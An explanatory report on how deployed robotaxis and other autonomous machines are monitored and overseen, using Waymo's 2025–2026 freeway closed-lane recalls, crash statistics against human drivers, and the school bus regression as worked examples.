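# Testing AI decisions in real use and keeping humans in charge: safeguards for deployed robots and autonomous devices

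## How checking in real use and human oversight are meant to prevent harm

Robots, driverless cars and automated medical and military devices choose their own physical actions, and a wrong choice can injure people. Manufacturers test these machines before release, but situations arise in use that no test covered. Two safeguards address the errors that result. In field monitoring, the manufacturer collects and reviews records of what its deployed machines do in order to find and correct unsafe behaviour. In human oversight, a person approves, supervises or assists in the machine's decisions, especially those that can do serious harm. Field monitoring mostly finds errors after they happen and helps prevent repeats, while a person overseeing the machine on site or remotely can sometimes stop an error before it causes harm.

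### A closed lane in California

On 18 May 2026, seven driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane in the San Francisco Bay Area and continued into lanes with active construction. In its filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who "felt utterly helpless" in a Waymo that went through cones, swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police, and who posted about it the next day.

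No person was in a position to prevent this. Nobody approved the manoeuvre, because a car at freeway speed cannot wait for someone to agree to each lane change, and nobody sat behind the wheel to interrupt it. Waymo does have staff who give remote assistance, which is information or advice sent to a driverless vehicle while it continues to drive itself. But a car requests that help when its software registers a difficulty, and the software does not register one if it has not recognised a construction zone.

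Field monitoring led Waymo's Field Safety Committee to meet the day after the seven entries and restrict freeway driving. The company changed the software in June, and the cars returned to the freeways. In November, California barred the cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

### What tests before release leave out

Testing misses some faults because they are rare. If a fault occurs once in a million miles on average, a test programme of a million miles has a 37% chance of missing it, and the manufacturer needs about three million miles to cut that chance to 5%. Engineers can stage dangerous situations on a track or in simulation, but only the ones they have thought of. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes one that would be easy to overlook: a Waymo car followed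 an officer's directions at a junction, something briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists rare hazards and long unattended operation among the things that controlled physical experiments usually miss.

Surroundings also change after the test. Road crews set out cones overnight, and companies move into new towns. Waymo had reached 15 US cities by August 2026, and its cars kept running into situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A test result therefore holds only within operating limits, the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a machine may act (engineers say "operational design domain"). For robots, these limits are narrower than people tend to assume. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026),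 a survey of safety methods for robots, rejects labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad, because a result for one gripper, payload or workspace does not carry over to another.

Every software update changes the machine slightly and can introduce a fault into behaviour that worked before, which engineers call a regression. An update may raise average performance and still make one rare behaviour worse, so a better average score is a poor reason to release it. Waymo's 2025 recall over school buses looks like a case of this, because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software from the 20 August 2025 release onwards but before the 5 November release.

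People also change how they behave around a machine as they get used to it. Test staff know that they are testing. A customer who has used the machine for six months without incident behaves differently, and so may a pedestrian who has learned that driverless cars stop. These habits form after release, so earlier tests cannot measure them.

### The monitoring loop

The robot safety survey describes upkeep after release as a closed loop of validating, deploying, monitoring, diagnosing, restricting or updating, and revalidating. In practice, a manufacturer has to record what its machines do, detect unsafe behaviour in the records, diagnose the cause, restrict the machine or fix it, test the fix, release it in stages, and check that it worked. Waymo repeated this loop in 2026 to deal with its freeway problems, and most of the steps can be dated.

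Logs need to cover much more than crashes. The survey recommends logging near misses, unexpected stops, repeated retries and human corrections. It also recommends recording the software version, what the sensors observed, the action the software proposed and the action the machine carried out. A company that logged only collisions would have missed the closed-lane events behind Waymo's November recall, since Waymo reported no collision or injury in any of them.

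Detection means finding the event among a large amount of ordinary driving. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The committee began reviewing all six events on 20 April. This timing is roughly what one would expect, because one odd event is easier to put down to chance than six. Slow trends matter as well. If a robot's grasp gets a little worse each week, or its operators correct it more often, the safety margin is shrinking even though no single event counts as a failure.

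The right fix depends on why the software failed. If it did not perceive a closure, engineers must improve its recognition, but that won't help if it perceived the closure and ranked another hazard higher. Waymo's June update addressed both faults. It also made the car slow down whenever the software detected that it might be in a construction zone, which limits the harm even where recognition remains uncertain.

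A fix takes weeks, so the manufacturer first narrows the operating limits, which it can do without fully understanding the fault. After the Phoenix events, Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. In a separate recall that spring, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April while the full remedy was still in development, according to a letter from NHTSA. The weakness of such restrictions is that someone has to decide when to lift them. A month after Phoenix, cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between cones rather than past ramp signs.

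Engineers can test a fix in a vehicle without letting it act. The old version drives while the new version receives the same sensor data and computes what it would do, and the computer stores the answer for comparison. This adds no danger on the road and many vehicles can do it at once, so engineers could soon learn how often the new version would have stayed out of a lane that the old one entered. But they cannot learn what would have happened next. If the new version would have braked for traffic cones, the recording continues with a car that did not brake, so it cannot show whether a truck behind would have stopped in time or how the new version would have coped with the position its braking created. Engineers can observe those effects only when the new version controls the car, and by then its errors can hurt someone. They therefore use closed tracks, test vehicles with a safety driver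 (an employee who watches the automated system and takes over when necessary), and small first releases.

Releasing an update in stages has the same purpose, because any new fault would reach only a few vehicles at first. Waymo began installing the June software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. Freeway driving in the Bay Area resumed later, around the end of July. These steps counted as a recall, which is a formal safety correction that a manufacturer reports to a regulator. A recall may consist only of a software update, and none of the 3,871 vehicles in this one went to a garage.

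Confirming that a fix worked is hard because the evidence is that something didn't happen. To be 95% confident that cars now enter fewer than one closed lane in a thousand, a company needs its cars to pass about three thousand closures without entering any. Even then, according to the survey, a clean record may reflect limited use, incomplete reporting or luck. Waymo's fix did not pass this check in November. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways. Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country and on 19 November filed a new recall for closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still unfinished. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire driverless fleet. Waymo attributed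 the entries to unusual circumstances, so the cause may differ from the one in May, though entries from either cause could endanger road workers.

### Three jobs for a person

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, from oversight in a narrow sense, which often comes afterwards and detects or repairs failures. They add that oversight prevents nothing unless it can trigger some control. The monitoring loop is an example, because reviewing the Phoenix events protected nobody until the committee restricted the cars. To prevent harm during an event, a person needs a more direct role, and there are three main ones.

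| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time available | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A proposed action, before it happens | As long as the machine can safely wait | The machine does not act |
| Human supervision | The machine at work, continuously | The interval between the first sign of trouble and the harm, often seconds | The machine carries on |
| Help on request | The machine's question and the data sent with it | As long as the machine can safely hold its position | The machine stays put or enters a safe fallback state |

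A safe fallback state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition", is a stable state that a machine enters when it cannot continue safely. For example, it might stop at the roadside.

The last column matters most. Under human approval, an inattentive person who did nothing would only delay the action, which is safe where delay is harmless, but inattentive people usually click "approve" instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users of software agents, who face prompt after prompt and stop paying attention to what they are approving. Manheim and Homewood similarly criticize systems that include a human to tick a box but give that person no real way to disagree. Approval protects people only if the reviewer can refuse and has the time and information to decide whether to do so.

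Human supervision gives no protection when the supervisor isn't watching, and even an attentive supervisor has little time to act. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 29 metres a second, so it travels about 58 metres if the supervisor needs two seconds to notice traffic cones and take the wheel. Zhu and Cai caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the robot safety survey adds that the person also needs information, training, physical access and time. According to the survey, people are generally too slow to prevent collisions, loss of balance and contact with a robot arm, so these hazards require automatic protection. One form is a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a machine while it runs and can slow, restrict or stop it. People are better placed to resolve ambiguity, authorise dangerous actions and choose how to recover,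 provided the situation can wait.

Help on request looks like the most efficient form of oversight, since one person can serve many machines and attend only to the hard cases. But requests can arrive faster than people can answer them, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a human to confirm. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for remote assistance when unsure. He called the episode an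 "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software.

A small team can handle requests for help because they seldom coincide, but a power cut makes them coincide. In an invented example, ten assistants who need 30 seconds per answer can clear 1,200 requests an hour, so if 1,500 arrive, the queue grows by 300 every hour. A comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to a further difficulty. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so assistants who deal with each car separately may be unable to clear the jam. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. This reduced the human role, as Waymo had concluded that confirmation checks from its early deployment no longer suited the size of its fleet.

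Stopping is not always safe. A car stopped in freeway traffic is a hazard, and a robot that is balancing or carrying a load may do more damage by freezing than by finishing the movement. Designers have to work out what each machine should do when it gets no answer.

### Trusting the machine too much

All three arrangements depend on a person who checks the machine's decisions independently. Three related habits undermine that check.

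Over-trust is relying on a machine more than its reliability in the situation justifies. For example, an operations manager may be right that self-driving cars are generally reliable, but still over-trust them by leaving them on the freeway during a night of roadworks because they have driven well on city streets.

Automation bias is letting a machine's output replace one's own check, either by acting on a wrong recommendation or by missing something the machine did not flag. For example, a remote assistant might receive a camera image that shows cones blocking a lane, together with the software's suggestion that the lane is open, and confirm the suggestion without checking the image for cones.

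Automation complacency is watching a machine less closely because it usually works. For example, a safety driver might scan the road constantly in the first week but look up only now and then after fifty uneventful shifts. The driver may be right about how reliable the machine is. If it fails once in a thousand hours, looking away for a minute is nearly always harmless, so nothing in the driver's experience corrects the habit until the machine fails.

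These habits are hard to change just by telling people to be careful. Mitchell and colleagues return to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when he or she has to step in. They also note that people agree with a machine more readily when they see its answer before forming their own. Asking for the human's judgement first may therefore help, when there is time. Their evidence comes largely from people working with software, and drivers and nurses face different pressures, but people have also over-trusted physical machines in experiments.

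### When review makes things worse

A second pair of eyes seems as if it could only help. Simple arithmetic shows otherwise. Suppose the machine errs with probability *e*. A person reviews every decision, catches and corrects a share *d* of the errors, and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the machine's errors that the person misses. The second counts the good decisions that the person spoils.

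Human review can increase errors even when the reviewer rarely overrides a correct decision. Suppose a machine errs 1% of the time, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions, the machine makes 100 errors, and the reviewer catches 50 of them. The reviewer also overrides 99 of the 9,900 correct decisions. That leaves 149 errors, or about 1.5%, compared with 100 for the machine alone.

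Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With the same machine and the same 50% catch rate, the reviewer must wrongly override fewer than about one correct decision in 200. Even a reviewer who caught every error would barely reduce the total if they also overrode 1% of the correct decisions, leaving 99 errors per 10,000 decisions instead of 100.

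Over-trust lowers *d*. If the reviewer in the example catches only 10% of the machine's errors, the final error rate rises from about 1.5% to about 1.9%. In practice over-trust probably lowers *f* too, because a person who seldom questions the machine seldom overrides it wrongly. If *d* is 10% and *f* is 0.1%, the final rate is almost exactly 1%, the same as with no review. A reviewer who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so the review doesn't directly add or prevent any errors, but the organisation may believe that it has a safeguard and take fewer precautions elsewhere.

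Improving the machine makes the reviewer's task harder. Suppose the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions. The original reviewer, who catches half of its errors (*d* = 50%) and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct decisions (*f* = 1%), raises the error rate from 0.1% to about 1.05%, roughly ten times as high. The same reviewer is very useful where the machine is weak, reducing the error rate from 20% to 10.8% in cases where it errs a fifth of the time. This is the best argument for help on request, which directs human attention to decisions that the machine is likely to get wrong. The drawback is that the reviewer catches none of the errors that the machine fails to detect, and the closed lane may well have been one of those.

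The model treats all errors as equally harmful, which is a large simplification because they seldom are. In the first example, review prevents 50 errors and adds 99, so it still reduces total harm if a machine error does at least twice as much harm, on average, as a mistaken override. A car that drives into a construction zone can kill a worker, while a car that stops needlessly at an open lane will usually just annoy the people behind it. That difference favours review, even by a fairly error-prone reviewer. But a needless stop on a freeway can also cause a rear-end collision, so the ratio of harms has to come from evidence about the particular machine and the place where it works.

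## Waymo's crash record: what hundreds of millions of driverless miles can show

Comparing the safety of driverless cars and human drivers requires a crash rate for each. Among driverless-car companies, only Waymo publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate one. Its latest analysis, released on 24 September 2026, covers driving to the end of June. According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over those miles, they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 82% fewer crashes involving any injury.

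Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the approximate counts follow from those.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
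| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The expected numbers are estimates, and every percentage depends on them.

### How Waymo builds the human comparison rate

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of traffic volume for the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, so they weight each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

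They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Counting crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but a researcher who compared it with the figure of one in 200 would wrongly conclude that it crashes twice as often.

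Human drivers' crashes are also reported less completely than Waymo's. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, the federal regulator, which estimates that drivers never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human injury rate to account for the missing crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower rather than 82% lower. The researchers don't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage slightly.

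A crash counts regardless of who was at fault, and the researchers classify it by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo. But it counts only if something touched the Waymo, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. This could leave out crashes that a driverless car provokes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes that crash, but if nothing touched the Waymo, the crash would not have counted on a city street either. The comparison also excludes the cars' entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026, because they happened on freeways and nobody crashed.

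*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, puts the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, far below Waymo's estimate of 6.71. The IIHS rate covers the wider urban area, is not weighted by where Waymo drives and does not include unreported crashes. The study instead allowed for underreporting by discarding Waymo crashes too minor for most people to report. By this method, Waymo had about 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 90% fewer by Waymo's own method. Both methods show Waymo with far fewer injury crashes, but the size of the difference depends partly on choices that reasonable researchers make differently.

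### What three serious crashes can show

In June, Waymo (2026) reported that through March its cars had been in 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 94%. If 47 is 94% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes and Waymo had three.

With a count of three, luck matters. A fleet with a true average of six serious crashes over that distance could have had three, and so could a fleet with an average of one. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of *k* events is *e*^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*! when the average is *m*. A 95% interval contains the averages that fit reasonably well with a count of three. Its upper end is the average at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

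*e*^(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6) = 0.025

The solution, about 8.8, is the upper end of the range. The lower end, at which three or more crashes would happen 2.5% of the time, is about 0.6. Dividing both by the 50 crashes expected of human drivers gives 1.2% to 17.5%, so the data through March are consistent with a reduction of about 82% to 99%.

This calculation treats the human rate as exact. That rate comes from billions of miles of driving, so chance adds little error, but a flaw in how it was estimated could add more. Even so, the expected number would have to be more than five times too high for the correct number to be as low as 8.8, the upper end of the range.

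By the end of June the expected number had risen to 58 while Waymo's count was still three, which narrows the range to between 85% and 99%. The rise in Waymo's reported reduction from 92% to 94% and then 95% isn't evidence that the cars are getting safer. The 92% figure came from an analysis of 170.7 million miles through December 2025 and also implies about three crashes, so the cars seem to have driven another 100 million miles without adding to the count. At their earlier rate, they would have averaged 1.8 serious crashes over that distance, with about a 17% chance of having none. The count may also rise later, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only once a police report confirms its severity.

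The figure for all injuries is based on about 183 crashes, so chance affects it much less. The same method gives a range of roughly 79% to 85%. But unlike the figure for serious injuries, it depends on the correction for unreported crashes.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

The US had 1.02 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates the rate at 1.10 for 2025 and 1.19 for 2024. Deaths are so rare per mile that even a fleet with a very good record has to drive a long way before its death rate can prove anything.

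The arithmetic is the same as for a rare fault in testing. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet that drives *n* miles without a death therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need 250 million miles without a death. At the current rate of 1.02, it would need about 294 million. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and concluded that test driving alone could not establish their safety before release.

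Waymo's cars have now driven about that far, but not without a death. They have been in at least three fatal crashes:

- In January 2025 in San Francisco, a speeding car hit another vehicle, which ran into the back of an empty Waymo standing in traffic. One person died and seven were injured, NBC Bay Area reported.
- In September 2025 in Tempe, near Phoenix, an empty Waymo was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into its rear left corner and fell, according to Waymo's federal filing, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled, Boing Boing (2025) reported.
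- In August 2026 in Dallas, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo, which slowed but still made contact. The pedestrian died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

A fair comparison with the human death rate has to include these crashes, even though none of the accounts points to a driving error by the Waymo. The human rate also includes crashes in which somebody ran into a driver waiting at a light.

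The IIHS study allows a rough version of that comparison. In the areas it covered, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes. Waymo's cars were in two, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe. The Dallas crash isn't counted because it happened after June and outside the five areas. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six. So the record favours Waymo, but it doesn't yet rule out that its cars are in fatal crashes as often as human drivers are. With only one more fatal crash, the whole interval would fall below the number expected at the human rate at around 400 million miles, which the cars could reach early in 2027.

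Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths, and it does not publish one. It points to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's software in place of the drivers. The results are encouraging, although they are only simulated. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

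### Checking a company's own numbers

Waymo writes the crash reports, counts the miles and calculates the results. In January 2026, the transport writer David Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open, and Quartz noted that critics want more independent evaluations.

Waymo replies that federal rules oblige it to report its crashes, that anyone can download its data and repeat the analysis, and that its research has been peer reviewed. The largest reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Reviewers can check the method, but they don't count the crashes themselves. Waymo also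 discloses its mileage voluntarily, though an error there would have to be enormous to matter. If the cars had driven only half as far as Waymo says, three serious crashes would still be about 90% fewer than expected.

IIHS researchers did their own count, starting with every crash that driverless-car companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes, then read the descriptions of the remaining 736. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes. 22% of the crashes met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of them in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval for the reduction: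 60% to 75%).

Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin its rate was 3% higher, but it had driven very little there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the weak result in San Francisco might reflect inconsistent reporting, and the study's numbers support this. Injury crashes made up 53% of the human crashes on record in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco's police probably record fewer minor ones. Waymo's cars were in only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show much. The rate was 19% above the human one, but the interval ran from 62% fewer crashes to almost four times as many.

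Independent researchers also rely on crash descriptions that the companies wrote, and the wording can mislead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from every driverless-car company. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had run into the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the contact data to work out who hit whom in rear-end crashes. Driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic also made up smaller shares of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These shares can't show how often the cars crash, but calculating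 them doesn't require mileage figures, and they are consistent with the crash types in which Waymo reports its largest reductions.

Insurance claims don't depend on Waymo's descriptions or police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. It found nine for property damage and two for bodily injury, rates 88% and 92% below those of human drivers. With only two injury claims, the 92% figure is imprecise, and its interval runs from about 71% to 99%. But this study comes closest to measuring fault, because a liability claim is a demand for money from somebody who blames the Waymo.

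### Easy roads, empty cars and a low bar

Waymo's cars drive on city streets that the company has mapped in advance, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Comparing their crashes with human drivers' crashes in the same places removes much, but not all, of this advantage. The researchers cannot adjust for the time of day, because official traffic estimates are annual averages. Speed may also matter. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Part of that gap comes from missing speed limits in the human data, but a fleet that mostly keeps to slow streets will have milder crashes however well it drives.

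Waymo's safety record is stronger for being consistent across cities. Its reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, two cities with very different streets. But the same results may not hold in new places. The comparison does not include Dallas or Houston, where Waymo opened its service to everyone in August 2026.

About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes also had nobody on board, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be injured. Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Having nobody on board does prevent injuries, but it isn't evidence that the software drives well. Waymo's best answer is that crashes that set off airbags fell by the same 82% as crashes with injuries, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is in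 the car.

Waymo's safety advantage also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA called it far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues say more mildly that a rate below the human average does not by itself make a car "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The insurance study also compared Waymo with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, a somewhat harder test because those cars tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. But people driving those newer cars can still be drunk, so the test raises the standard for the vehicle more than for the driver.

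### Many software versions in one average

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover different versions of its software, because the company keeps changing it and the total goes back to the early years of its service. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, explains why this troubles insurers. Human drivers as a group change slowly, so last year's crash rate is a good guide to this year's, but each software release can change a driverless fleet's risk overnight.

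Waymo answers, correctly, that most of the miles are recent. Its cars have driven roughly four-fifths of them since the start of 2025, including about 37% in the first half of 2026. Waymo adds that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, and that dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse.

Each software version has too few crashes to show reliably whether it is less safe than the one before. Suppose Waymo uses one release for five weeks, in which the fleet drives 20 million miles. At its usual rate, the fleet would have about 13 injury crashes, but chance could easily produce anything from 7 to 21. If the release made injury crashes 50% more frequent, the average would rise to about 20, which is still within that range. Serious injuries are rarer, so they would help even less. If a release made them ten times as frequent, the fleet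 would average about two in those five weeks and would have none about one time in nine.

Crash totals therefore measure how Waymo's past software versions did on average, and reveal a fault in the current version only if the fault is large or has been there for a long time. Waymo says it relies on tests and a formal safety review to decide whether a new release is ready, and uses the crash record to check afterwards that this process works. This approach is sensible, but the 95% figure does not guarantee the same result for the current software.

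### One bad behaviour inside a good average

A car can handle one situation badly and still have an excellent average. If Waymo's software had a fault near schools that had caused five more serious-injury crashes by June 2026, the total would have been eight instead of three. Waymo could still have reported 86% fewer such crashes than human drivers, but nobody would accept five badly injured children just because the cars drive well at intersections.

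Waymo's own breakdown by crash type shows 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 2 single-vehicle crashes instead of 72. The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. The IIHS study found no sign that Waymos were causing such crashes by braking abruptly. Drivers ran into Waymos 40% less often than into other cars, although with only 13 such crashes the margin of error just includes no difference.

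Categories this broad still hide a fault that appears only in a particular place. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA opened an investigation, its second in a short time into how the company's cars behave around children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026). One crash may be weak evidence about the software, because an attentive human driver might have hit the child too. Crash statistics also leave out behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

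## Waymo and stopped school buses: a fault found in use, a fix, and further violations

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers generally must stop and wait until the arm folds back. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove on too soon. They hit nobody, although in one case a student was still in the road.

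### How the fault arose

Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. For example, a Waymo should move if it is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out. To tell whether the car is blocking another vehicle, the software predicts what that vehicle will do, and the release of 20 August 2025 changed how it made those predictions. Waymo described the result in recall report 25E084, filed with NHTSA that December. A car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and it drove on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

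The fault was a regression. Earlier releases also had the feature for clearing the way, but according to Waymo, the cars began moving off early only with the August release.

The fault came from a combination of parts that each seemed to work. The cars detected the buses and slowed or stopped for them. The new prediction method was presumably better than the old one in most traffic, or Waymo would not have released it. But in one unusual situation it wrongly predicted that a vehicle was trying to get past, and the feature for clearing the way, working as designed, gave that priority over staying stopped. An engineer could have passed every part in separate tests, and could also have passed the whole car if the test ended once it stopped. A test would expose the fault only if the bus stayed there with its arm out for as long as a real bus would.

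After Waymo's fix, the software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended arm, so a wrong prediction should no longer set the car moving. This is more reliable than improving the prediction, which would still have had to be right every time. But a car can still pass a stopped bus if it does not recognise the signals, or if a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer, as one did in Austin on 12 January 2026.

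| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release that introduced the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
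| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 driving systems |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on a fix and another 18 to finish installing it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 18 million miles in that time. Waymo's chronology lists no restriction during those weeks on where or when the cars could drive.

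### Who found it first

According to Waymo, its field monitoring identified a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus on 22 September, then continued before the bus had retracted its arm. The police issued no citation. The company says its engineers traced the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the arm out.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the regulator's investigation, cites a media report of an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September. The car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students getting off.

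These may be one event that Waymo described loosely, or two events on the same day. The date matches, but Waymo gives no location, and slowing to 5 miles an hour is not quite the same as stopping. Neither document mentions the other's version.

They also don't show who noticed the problem first. Waymo says that the 22 September event later proved to be the earliest one known, but not when its monitoring picked it up. Its engineers found the cause sometime in the month when NHTSA opened its case. Monitoring clearly helped, because a company can see a rate rise only if it has been counting, but the press coverage could have prompted the analysis.

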